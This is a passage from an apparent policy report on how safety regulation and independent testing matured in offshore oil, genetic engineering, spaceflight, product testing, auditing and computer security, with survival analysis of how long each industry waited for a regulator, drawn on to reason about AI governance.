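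Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster. An inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster, and Cullen found such inspections too superficial to test how well the operator managed safety. An inspector checking for required equipment could easily miss the most important question on Piper Alpha, which was how one shift told the next that a valve was missing.

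Cullen's report came out on 12 November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 recommendations at once (Barrell, 1992). Following one of them, it moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to a specialist division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). This separated promotion of the oil industry from its regulation, 15 years after Britain had moved its nuclear inspectors out of the energy ministry. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) dates the completion of the new system to November 1995, more than seven years after the disaster.

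Under that system, it is a crime to operate a platform without a safety case that the HSE has accepted. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. For an imaginary gas platform, they might look like this:

- **Scope:** The case covers this platform with up to 120 people aboard and gas at or below a stated pressure. If the operator connects a new well, it has to revise the case.
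- **Objectives:** The risk of a major accident is as low as reasonably practicable, and everyone can shelter from a fire for long enough to escape.
- **Arguments:** Detectors will notice a leak and close the valves within seconds. The remaining gas will burn out before the walls of the shelter fail.
- **Evidence:** The operator supplies test results for the detectors and valves, calculations of how hot the fire would get, records of drills and a probabilistic risk assessment.

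Reviewers start by assuming that the platform is unsafe, and the operator has to persuade them otherwise. The operator can choose how to meet the objectives, which is useful when platforms differ and engineers keep finding better methods. But the HSE needs inspectors who can spot a bad argument, which takes more skill than checking a list.

HSE estimated that the change had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. In an interim evaluation, it found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk and reported that workers felt more confident. This is only modest evidence, because HSE was evaluating its own reform at an early stage.

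Acheampong and other researchers in Aberdeen later found that hardly anyone had analysed how the rules affected safety. They studied oil and gas leaks, which matter because Piper Alpha began with one. According to Energy Voice, their main result was that leaks fell by an average of 3.2 per cent a year from 1995 to 2011, after adjusting for the age and type of installation, or about 40 per cent over the 16 years.

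The researchers credited the safety case regime, but their data begin in the year operators finished introducing it. The data therefore show that leaks declined under the regime, but not how that decline compares with the earlier trend. The industry was also running its own safety campaigns. According to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, trade associations started one in 1997 because they feared that earlier gains were slipping, and a later campaign to halve leaks by March 2013 cut them by 48 per cent.

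Major leaks, which could cause another Piper Alpha, are the most worrying part of the record and a serious weakness in the case for the regime. Offshore Technology reports 73 leaks of all sizes in 2016 and quotes Howard Harte, an HSE manager, who said that smaller leaks had become less common but that major ones showed no "discernible reduction".

Britain has not had another platform disaster on that scale, but such disasters were already rare, with one in the 21 years from the first gas coming ashore to 1988. If the risk had not changed, the chance of none in the next 38 years would have been about one in six. The record is therefore some evidence that the risk fell, but not strong evidence. On the scale from 0 to 3, the regime scores 3 for legal authority, and its effect on major accidents is best rated "unknown".

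Critics also argue that safety cases give false assurance, because they are hard to write well and their flaws are hard to detect. The clearest example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise, left 40 per cent of the hazards open and failed to classify another 30 per cent. A careful safety case, prepared by people willing to find faults, would probably have identified the danger. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

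### Genetic engineering before any accident

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, made the first recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some of the DNA came from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg had considered putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held back because other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. The following year, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a method simple enough for many other laboratories to copy.

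In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The pause was voluntary, and no scientist is widely known to have broken it.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work and to match the precautions to the likely danger. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels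 of physical containment and banned a few experiments.

Scientists and the NIH could act within two years of the letter partly because the people who best understood the hazard had raised it themselves. Most American researchers in the field also depended on federal grants, so the NIH could attach conditions to its money without waiting for Congress. Few companies had anything to lose, and Genentech, which would lead the new industry, was two months old when the guidelines came out. Laboratories also had long experience of handling dangerous germs, so they did not need to invent containment from scratch.

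The guidelines had weaknesses that a disaster might have exposed. They did not bind private companies that took no federal money, and in 1977 Congress debated several bills to close this gap but passed none. The NIH also promoted the research it regulated, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had done, so it scores only 1 for independence.

The NIH relaxed the rules substantially from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. By then researchers had tested some of the original fears. NIH scientists found that mice exposed to bacteria engineered to carry the DNA of a mouse tumour virus became infected far less easily than mice exposed to the virus itself. Specialists had also concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic.

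James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake. The scientists of 1974 almost certainly did overestimate the danger of routine work. Laboratories have since done enormous numbers of these experiments with much lighter precautions, and no known epidemic has resulted. An absence of illness under strict containment would have been weaker evidence, because the containment might have been the reason for it.

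The pause was still reasonable, because nobody had the evidence in 1974 and waiting a few months did little harm. The NIH also learned well, later relaxing the rules after it had studied the danger. It could change them easily because they were only guidelines. If Congress had written the 1976 precautions into law, relaxing them might have taken much longer.

Genetic engineering is also hard to score on the maturity scale. A regime that acts before anyone is hurt has no earlier trend of harm, so a scorer can't credit it with reducing harm. Vermeer suggests that a similar model might suit AI that is easy to obtain but very dangerous. He also warns that physical things are much easier to control than information, and the 1976 guidelines applied to laboratory experiments.

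### Private spaceflight and the bar on rules

In June 2004, SpaceShipOne became the first privately built craft to carry a pilot into space. That December, Congress gave the FAA authority over the safety of people on commercial spacecraft but barred it for eight years from proposing most rules to protect them. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) explains that supporters call this a "learning period", in which companies can develop their craft without burdensome regulation.

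The FAA can still make rules to protect people on the ground, and it sets basic training and medical requirements. Operators must tell passengers about the risks in writing and tell them that the government has not certified the craft as safe. The FAA may also regulate a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or come close to doing so.

Congress first extended the bar from 2012 to 2015, and later to 2023. After several shorter extensions, a December 2024 law moved the end date from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2028, which FAA's *Human Space Flight* lists as the current expiry date.

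The only fatal accident so far happened on 31 October 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight over California. The craft had a movable tail, called a feather, that slowed and steadied it on the way down. The co-pilot was supposed to unlock the feather at 1.4 times the speed of sound but unlocked it at about 0.8. Air pressure then forced the tail upwards and tore the craft apart. The co-pilot died and the pilot was badly hurt.

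FAA rules already required applicants for a test permit to analyse hazards that could result from human error, but Scaled Composites, which built and operated the craft, assumed that trained pilots would always use the feather correctly. The FAA noticed that the analysis fell short of the rule and responded with a waiver, announced in July 2013 (FAA, 2013), followed by two more in 2014. NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) found that Scaled had not requested the first waiver and that the FAA did not know whether the company's precautions would protect against a single mistake. According to Scientific American, FAA managers had also kept some of their staff's questions from reaching the company.

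The NTSB blamed the crash on Scaled's failure to guard against a single human error. It made ten recommendations, eight of them to the FAA's space office, but did not ask for new regulations. The accident met the exception in the law, so the FAA could have written a rule, but it did not. In November 2015, about 13 months after the crash, Congress extended the bar to 2023. A fatal accident therefore doesn't always bring stricter regulation, especially if the victim is a test pilot and the industry has few customers.

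The safety record is too short to show whether the bar is a good idea. The Congressional Research Service counts one catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital launches, or 2.8 per cent, but with so few launches the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1 per cent to about 14 per cent. Flights have become more common, though. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 12 commercial operations with people aboard in 2023, up from one in 2020.

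Supporters of the bar argue that rules would freeze designs before engineers know which ones are safest. The Alliance for Space Development draws a comparison with the early years of aviation, when companies improved their aircraft quickly and regulators came later. The comparison is partly right, but that period ended when the aviation industry asked for federal rules, 12 years after the first scheduled airline began flying. The spaceflight companies on the FAA's industry advisory committee unanimously support the bar, and the committee has said the industry may not be ready for regulation for decades.

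The bar was also supposed to give companies time to agree on voluntary standards, but they have made little progress. The industry committee called the use of published standards "minimal". The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that studied the question for the government in 2023, found no sign that the bar had helped produce standards and recommended letting it expire. The FAA suggested that companies might have written more standards if they had expected regulation. This is plausible, since a company has more reason to help write a standard that the regulator may later use.

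The FAA also has a legal duty to promote commercial spaceflight, as it once had for aviation. Congress removed the aviation duty in 1996 after a major crash but kept the one for spaceflight.

Even if the bar ends on time, passengers won't have general safety rules immediately. In 2023 the FAA expected to need about five years from the start of its preparations to publish a final rule. It can't propose a rule before 2028, so a final rule before 2030 looks unlikely. Meanwhile, the government is concentrating on increasing the number of launches. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), an article from the law firm Wiley, describes proposals from November 2026 that would support a target of 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030 and clarify when an operator must abort a flight.

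## Independent testers and auditors: ships, electrical goods, cars, accounts and computer security

Most organisations that evaluate AI can't forbid anything, so their closest forerunners are the surveyors, laboratories and accountants who judge other people's products and books, rather than regulators such as the FAA. These evaluators depend on others to act on their findings, such as an insurer who refuses cover or a buyer who chooses a different car.

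The table below shows the time from the start of organised testing to a milestone at which outsiders had good reason to trust the results. Every choice of milestone is debatable.

| What people tested | Who paid | Who relied on the result | What protected independence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Insurers, then shipowners | Insurers and merchants | A joint committee of insurers, merchants and shipowners | 74 years (1760–1834) |
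| Boilers | Boiler owners, through premiums | Owners, later state governments | The inspector's employer paid for explosions | 49 years (1866–1915) |
| Electrical goods | Insurers, then manufacturers | Insurers and city inspectors | Non-profit status and factory checks | 12 years (1894–1906) |
| Cars | Mainly governments, motoring clubs and insurers | Car buyers | Testers buy cars from dealers | 15 years (1979–1994) |
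| Company accounts | The audited company | Investors and lenders | Conflict-of-interest rules, later an oversight board | 69 years (1933–2002) |
| Computer security | The US government, then vendors | Government buyers | Government evaluators, then accredited laboratories | More than 30 years, censored (1983–2014) |

### Testers who worked for insurers

Insurers in eighteenth-century London needed to know whether a ship was sound before they covered it. In 1760 customers of Lloyd's coffee house formed a society to pay for surveys, and it printed its first register a few years later. The surveyors gave each hull a vowel, from A for the best to U for the worst, and graded the ship's equipment as good, middling or bad.

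Surveyors paid by insurers had no reason to please shipowners, but their grades could still be unfair. In the late 1790s the society began to grade ships largely by their age and place of building, which favoured ships built on the Thames. Angry shipowners started a rival register in 1799, and the competition nearly ruined both. The two merged in 1834 under a committee of merchants, shipowners and insurers, and the merged society is now called Lloyd's Register.

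Shipowners now pay the classification societies that survey and certify their ships, and can switch to a more lenient one. Many governments also delegate official safety inspections to these societies. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany, and French courts later held the Italian society that had certified it partly responsible. Ship classification was almost 240 years old by then, but its age did not prevent bad surveys, just as age did not prevent the capture of Japan's nuclear regulator.

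Boiler insurers had a better incentive to inspect carefully. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after the *Sultana* disaster, and sold inspection and insurance together, so it paid for the damage if its inspector passed a bad boiler. But it could protect only people near the boilers it insured, and American manufacturers had no common standard to build to.

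In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907 and other states began to write their own, so manufacturers faced a growing set of conflicting requirements. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a single code in 1915. ASME had no power to enforce it, but states and cities wrote it into their laws, and insurance companies' inspectors still do many of the checks.

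Testing of electrical goods matured faster. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, came to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair for fire insurers. In 1894 he used insurers' money to open a small laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). This was only 12 years after Thomas Edison's first power station in New York began supplying customers.

UL later charged manufacturers for its tests, which gave it a reason to please them. A manufacturer could also send in an unusually good sample and sell something worse. In 1906 UL started a label service, and its inspectors visited factories to check that the goods matched the sample. Many cities' electrical codes came to require tested equipment, so a manufacturer without a label could lose much of its market even though UL had no power to ban a product. UL probably matured quickly because its tests were cheap and easy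 to repeat, and because its first backers lost money whenever a building burned down.

### Crash tests

In 1979 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began publishing the results of tests in which it drove cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour. The law required a test at only 30, so these crashes involved about 36 per cent more energy. A car that did badly could still be sold. The early results were tables of technical measurements, and NHTSA didn't introduce its simpler star ratings until 1993.

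The following year Charles Kahane, an NHTSA analyst, compared the scores with deaths in real head-on collisions between cars. After he allowed for differences such as weight, drivers of cars with good scores were roughly 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor scores. This is much better evidence of competence than most testers can offer, because it links test scores to actual deaths.

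European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups backed a similar programme, Euro NCAP, which published its first results in February 1997. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn the top rating for protecting adults, but a Volvo earned that rating, four stars, in July. The Rover 100 earned one star, and Rover stopped making it within a year.

Crash tests also show that manufacturers can improve a score more than they improve safety. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their designs, but when the institute tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles with its top driver-side rating in 2016, only one would have earned the same rating. The institute then began rating the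 passenger side too.

### When the audited firm pays the auditor

After the stock market crash of 1929, the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to have independent accountants check their accounts. The company chose the accountant and paid the fee. When a senator asked at a 1933 hearing who audited the auditors, an accountant answered that their conscience did.

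In 1938, about $19 million of assets at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, turned out not to exist. Its auditors had followed normal practice, which did not require them to look at the stock in the warehouses. In 1939, six years after auditors gained a legal mandate, the profession changed its standards to require them to observe the counting of stock and confirm debts with customers.

Who should audit the auditors remained largely unsettled until the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen would have risked losing both fees if it had refused to approve the accounts.

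The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. A compulsory charge, mostly on public companies, pays for the board, so the board does not depend on funding from the firms it inspects.

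The audited company still pays its auditor, and the board still found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections. The board selects many audits because they are riskier, and a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence, so the accounts may still be right.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence that the payment arrangement matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits at 473 factories. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, had them paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because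 the experiment changed several things at once, these results can't be attributed to the fee alone.

### How the Orange Book graded computers

By the late 1960s the American military wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, which created the risk that someone without clearance would read secret files. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts how the Defense Department first paid for research into secure systems, then decided in the late 1970s to grade commercial products instead. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later managed the development of a secure system at a manufacturer.

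According to *New vistas on info-system security*, manufacturers and the government agreed in late 1980 that manufacturers would pay to develop secure operating systems, the basic software that runs a computer, and the government would evaluate them. A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and communications security agency, took on the evaluations. In August 1983 the centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover.

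The table simplifies the definitions in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) and adds up Lipner's yearly counts of evaluations, which include some new versions of the same product.

| Grade | What the system had to do | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; it had failed to earn a higher grade | – |
| C1 | Let users keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Also identify each user and record actions that affect security | 32 |
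| B1 | Also label data by secrecy and enforce the labels whatever users want | 28 |
| B2 | Also follow a formal security model and deal with hidden ways of leaking data | 6 |
| B3 | Also keep the part that enforces security small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | Do the same as B3, with mathematical methods used to verify the design | 4 |

An evaluation began with a proposal from the manufacturer. Evaluators commented on the product during its development, usually until six to eight months before its release, and then analysed the design in depth. Finally they tested the finished product and tried to break into it. Manufacturers usually began normal sales during this last stage, so customers could buy the product before it had a grade.

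The first results surprised some manufacturers. A 1982 draft had listed IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that a new file was free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the computer down too much, but a competing product included it and earned C2.

Other disputes arose because the final criteria left out the draft's examples, and most of the people applying the criteria hadn't written them. Evaluators and manufacturers posted more than 2,500 messages on an online forum about what the criteria meant. One message from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents even for C2, where the criteria barely mentioned them. Manufacturers hired people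 to write these documents, but their own developers didn't use them.

### Slow evaluations and fast products

The centre completed only 24 evaluations from 1984 to 1991, an average of three a year. The highest grades took longest. Work on Blacker, a set of devices to protect a military network, began in 1984, and Blacker received an A1 grade in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

Common products also had trouble. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in the summer of 1996, and it earned a C2 grade in December 1999. Buyers who waited for the grade had less than three months before its successor, Windows 2000, went on sale in February 2000. An earlier version of Windows NT had received C2 in 1995, but only for computers with no network connection and a disabled floppy disk drive.

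Networks were a general weakness of the scheme. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* explains that the classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. In 1991 the National Research Council found that evaluators had examined every graded computer without network software, although many would be connected to networks. For some, adding this software formally cancelled the grade.

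The centre did try to keep up with new versions through a programme that let manufacturers of C2 and B1 products carry a grade over to an improved version without repeating the whole evaluation. The Council thought this was still too burdensome. It recommended that independent experts check a design early, and that manufacturers then use organised reports from users to find and fix faults. Products would reach the market sooner, but the first customers would take on more of the risk.

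### Why the government abandoned the scheme

The centre's staff expected manufacturers to start at C2 and then move up. Few moved up, because hardly anyone wanted the higher grades. Most commercial customers had no use for secrecy labels, and even the military found them awkward. The Naval Research Laboratory studied a military email system that enforced the labels strictly and found it almost unusable.

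In Lipner's own project, slow development and weak demand made each other worse. His employer, Digital Equipment, conceived a system for the A1 grade in 1981 and began full field tests in late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models, and many customers had moved to individual workstations. Digital cancelled the project in 1990 because too few people would buy the system.

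The government lowered its ambitions with a 1987 policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, and most major manufacturers earned C2 for their standard operating systems. The features it required are now common. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway, but concludes that the scheme probably did more harm than good because it diverted so much research and engineering into features nobody used.

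The centre also refused to evaluate foreign companies' products. European governments wrote their own criteria, and a manufacturer that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. By the end of the 1990s the United States and its partners had agreed to replace both systems with the Common Criteria.

### What the Common Criteria repaired and repeated

By 2006, 22 countries accepted each other's Common Criteria certificates at the four lower levels of assurance, so one evaluation could serve many countries. Evaluations no longer depended on a small government staff, because accredited private laboratories did the testing and a government body reviewed their work. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) reports that the number of products with American certificates rose from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006.

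The scheme also separated a product's features from the depth of the checks on them. A manufacturer wrote a list of security claims, and the laboratory tested whether the product met them. This was more flexible than a single grade, but a certificate no longer meant much to a buyer who hadn't read the claims. A manufacturer could remove a feature from the evaluation after the laboratory found a flaw in it.

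Private laboratories also brought back the problem of manufacturers paying the people who test their products. In the United States, a manufacturer chose one of ten laboratories and negotiated the price. Accreditation and review by an NSA-run body gave some protection, but a laboratory still had a reason to keep its customers happy. Independence therefore fell from 2 under the Orange Book to 1, on the scale from 0 to 3.

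Delays continued. Preparing the documents took about six months on average before testing could start. Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) quotes a Cisco manager as saying the process commonly took 10 to 18 months and a product could be obsolete by the end. His company had an interest in faster approval, but buyers had a similar complaint. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought certified products, 10 told GAO the versions on the official list were not the latest. In one year the American scheme lost about ten of the experts who reviewed the laboratories' work, and each replacement needed one to two years of training.

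American officials estimated that each evaluation led to two or three fixes, and six of seven manufacturers that GAO visited thought evaluation had improved how they developed software. But nobody had measured whether certified products were more secure. The laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with manufacturers, so the scheme's managers had not collected totals of the flaws found. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quotes Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and prominent critic, who considered evaluation "no worse than any other inspection process" but not worth its cost.

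Independent researchers began exposing large numbers of flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, and certified products fared no better than others. Windows 2000 received its certificate in October 2002, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through computers running it. The certificate was technically accurate, because the requirements that Windows 2000 met were meant to stop only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to break in, but those requirements were a poor guide for anyone connecting a computer to the internet.

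In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and it replaced them with narrow tests of particular features. More than 30 years after the Orange Book came out, broad evaluation of operating systems had not reached the milestone of results that outsiders could trust, so operating systems are a censored case. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) calls for a permanent body to keep rewriting the standards for AI audits, because there too criteria fall behind the product.

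### Nine auditing regimes compared

These cases don't show when a government should do the testing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight of them American. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms in the European Union, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. For each one, the paper looks at who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

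Public bodies did more of this work where four conditions were strong:

- The audit involved sensitive information.
- It was costly to verify that a firm followed the rules.
- The risks were uncertain.
- A failure could badly hurt third parties.

Public bodies also did more where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation they take part in all three stages. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the government mainly checks those bodies. There are far too many devices for officials to test each one, and the potential harm is fairly low.

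Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps for deciding who should audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is, using the four conditions. If it is critical, it needs a public body or an auditor whom a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could build them. If there are many audits and little sensitive information, private auditors may be better.
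3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

For AI, they conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of advanced models.

They also estimated that the number of people public bodies employ for this work ranges from about 1,800 in aviation and 1,200 for medical devices to fewer than 30 each for radio devices and company accounts. The figure for accounts must leave out most of the staff of the PCAOB, which employs several hundred people. The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but leaving it out makes the audit of accounts look much easier to supervise than it is.

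The study describes who does the auditing but, as its authors acknowledge, doesn't measure whether the audits work. Several of its measures are also rough. For example, it estimates uncertainty partly from the length of technical standards, and required skills from salaries. With only nine cases, a different choice of industries could change the pattern.

The Orange Book, which is not among the nine, is a useful check on the pattern. Its evaluations involved military secrets, verification was very expensive, the risks were hard to estimate and a leak could endanger the country. As the pattern would predict, a public body wrote the criteria and did the evaluations. When the number of products grew, the work moved to private laboratories, which fits the second step. But operating-system evaluations were not worth their cost under either arrangement. The four conditions leave out how fast products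 change, which caused much of the trouble in computer security.

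## Whether the industries share a common pace

The second premise of the forecasting argument is that past high-hazard industries matured at a roughly regular pace. Testing it requires intervals that start from the same kind of event and end at the same milestones. The table below gives the time from first commercial use to the first national safety statute and to a separate regulator. A separate regulator is a public body that can refuse permission or punish by a stated standard and has no duty to promote the industry.

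| Industry | First commercial use | Years to first safety statute | Years to a separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US private human spaceflight | First paying passenger, 2021 | −17 | None after 5 |
| US nuclear power | Shippingport, 1957 | −11 | 17 |
| British offshore oil and gas | First gas ashore, 1967 | 4 | 24 |
| US drugs | Aspirin, 1899 | 7 | 39 |
| US aviation | First scheduled airline, 1914 | 12 | 83 |
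| US steamboats | *Clermont*, 1807 | 31 | 45 |
| US genetic engineering (laboratory work) | Engineered insulin, 1982 | None after 44 | None after 44 |

Some of these entries are debatable. Medicines are much older than Congress, so the drugs row starts with aspirin, an early mass-produced synthetic drug. Starting in 1789, when Congress first met, would lengthen the gap from 7 years to 117. The table counts the 2004 spaceflight law as a safety statute, even though it bars the FAA from writing most rules to protect passengers. In genetic engineering, the FDA judges finished medicines such as insulin, but the NIH still funds laboratory research and writes the safety guidelines for it.

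The median interval from first commercial use to a statute is 7 years, and the intervals range from 17 years before first use to more than 44 years after it. The two negative intervals belong in the median because governments sometimes legislate before an industry has any customers. Leaving them out would raise the median to 12 years and lead a forecaster to expect every law to come after commercial use begins.

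Five of the seven industries got a separate regulator, after 17, 24, 39, 45 and 83 years, so the longest wait was almost five times the shortest. Aviation had the longest wait because the FAA kept its duty to promote flying until 1996. American flying became very safe in the meantime, so a long wait for this milestone doesn't prove that an industry was badly run.

Intervals can also differ widely between countries for the same technology. Nuclear power got a separate regulator after 17 years in the United States, 18 in Britain and 46 in Japan. Private testers were no more consistent, and those that earned outsiders' trust took between 12 and 74 years to do so.

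### Counting the industries that are still waiting

Spaceflight and genetic engineering are censored cases, meaning that their waits have not yet ended. Those waits have lasted at least 5 and 44 years, respectively. Leaving them out would bias the result towards industries whose waits have ended, while treating them as complete would understate their length.

Survival analysis is a way to use such cases. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Each case counts for as long as somebody observed it and then drops out of the calculation. For the seven industries, it works like this:

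1. All seven start without a separate regulator. Spaceflight drops out after 5 years, which leaves six under observation.
2. Nuclear power gets its regulator at 17 years, so five of the six, or 83 per cent, are still waiting.
3. Offshore oil and gas follows at 24 years. Four of the remaining five are still waiting, and four-fifths of 83 per cent is 67 per cent.
4. Drugs follow at 39 years, which brings the share down to 50 per cent.
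5. Genetic engineering drops out at 44 years without changing the share. Only steamboats and aviation are left.
6. Steamboats get their regulator at 45 years, which halves the share to 25 per cent. Aviation brings it to zero at 83 years.

The estimated share of industries without a separate regulator is therefore 100 per cent after 10 years, 67 per cent after 25 and 25 per cent after 50. The median wait is 39 years.

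This method assumes that an industry that drops out of observation early has the same prospects as those that remain. That is doubtful for spaceflight, since Congress has repeatedly extended the ban on passenger safety rules.

### Survivorship bias

The seven industries are well known partly because most of them have famous regulators. People write histories of the FAA and the FDA, so a forecaster who draws cases from those histories will rarely find an industry that never got a regulator. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some test.

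Two other cases show how much this matters. British factories used high-pressure boilers on land for about a century without regular state inspection. American companies have sold software as a separate product since about 1969, and no federal regulator sets general security standards for it. The last row of the table below also adds five hypothetical industries that each went 60 years without a separate regulator.

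| Cases included | Still waiting after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five that finished | 100% | 60% | 20% | 39 years |
| All seven in the first table | 100% | 67% | 25% | 39 years |
| Those seven, land boilers and software | 100% | 75% | 47% | 45 years |
| Those nine and five invented cases | 100% | 85% | 68% | 83 years |

The median more than doubled from the first row to the last, even though none of the successful industries took longer. Nobody has a complete list of dangerous industries, so we don't know how many forgotten cases belong in the table. The true median could easily be well above 39 years.

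The bias can also run the other way. An industry may have no regulator because it turned out to be fairly safe, as most genetic engineering did. A forecaster could reasonably leave such an industry out of a reference class of dangerous ones, but it is hard to make that choice fairly once the outcome is known.

### Elapsed time or events?

Safety institutions took different lengths of time to mature in different industries. Officials have to learn the technology, engineers have to agree on standards, and legislators have to draft bills. The simplest explanation of a common pace would have been that these jobs take about as long in each industry.

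A weaker version of this idea fits better, in which every industry has the same small chance of getting a separate regulator in any given year. The seven industries went a total of 257 years without one, during which five regulators appeared, a chance of about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, 82 per cent of industries would still have no separate regulator after 10 years, 61 per cent after 25 and 38 per cent after 50. Given how few cases there are, this is reasonably close to the 100, 67 and 25 per cent from the survival analysis.

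But a constant yearly chance of getting a regulator produces widely varying waits. One industry in ten would have its regulator within about 5 years, and one in ten would still lack one after 118. So even if the industries share a common rate, a forecaster couldn't use it to predict the decade in which a regulator would appear.

The rival explanation is that events cause institutions to mature. As people use a technology more, more accidents happen, and a disaster or a change in politics gives reformers an opening. Four of the five separate regulators followed a disaster. Steamboats got theirs after the *Henry Clay* fire, drugs after the sulfanilamide deaths, and offshore oil after Piper Alpha. In aviation, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the industry in October 1996, five months after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

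Some of these cases are better evidence than others. Steamboat accidents killed people nearly every year, and American airlines had a run of fatal crashes in the mid-1990s. Almost any reform in those years would have followed a recent disaster, even if the disaster didn't prompt it. Disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha were much rarer, so a reform within three years of that one is less likely to be a coincidence.

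Disasters also often fail to produce regulation. Two steamboat bills failed after fatal explosions, and after the SpaceShipTwo crash of 2014, Congress extended a ban on safety rules. In nuclear power, politics rather than a public disaster led Congress to create a separate regulator. Accumulated use can't explain the first nuclear statute either, because it passed in 1946, before anyone had sold nuclear electricity.

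Events explain the historical dates better than elapsed time does, but partly because the list of events includes disasters, growing use and political openings, so a historian can find something to fit almost any date. Time probably matters as well, because reformers need it to prepare. Congress, for example, already had a drug bill to work on when the sulfanilamide deaths occurred. A forecaster who accepts that both events and time matter has to predict disasters and politics, which is much harder than adding 39 years to a starting date.

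### Do organisations learn from failure?

If disasters drive maturation, organisations should improve more after failures than after successes. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested this on rocket launches, where failures are obvious and fairly common, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in strategy+business, the study covered more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures.

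Madsen and Desai estimated how an organisation's past successes and failures changed the chance that its next launch would fail. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, they would lose half of what they learned from failures in about six years, and half of what they learned from successes in about eight months.

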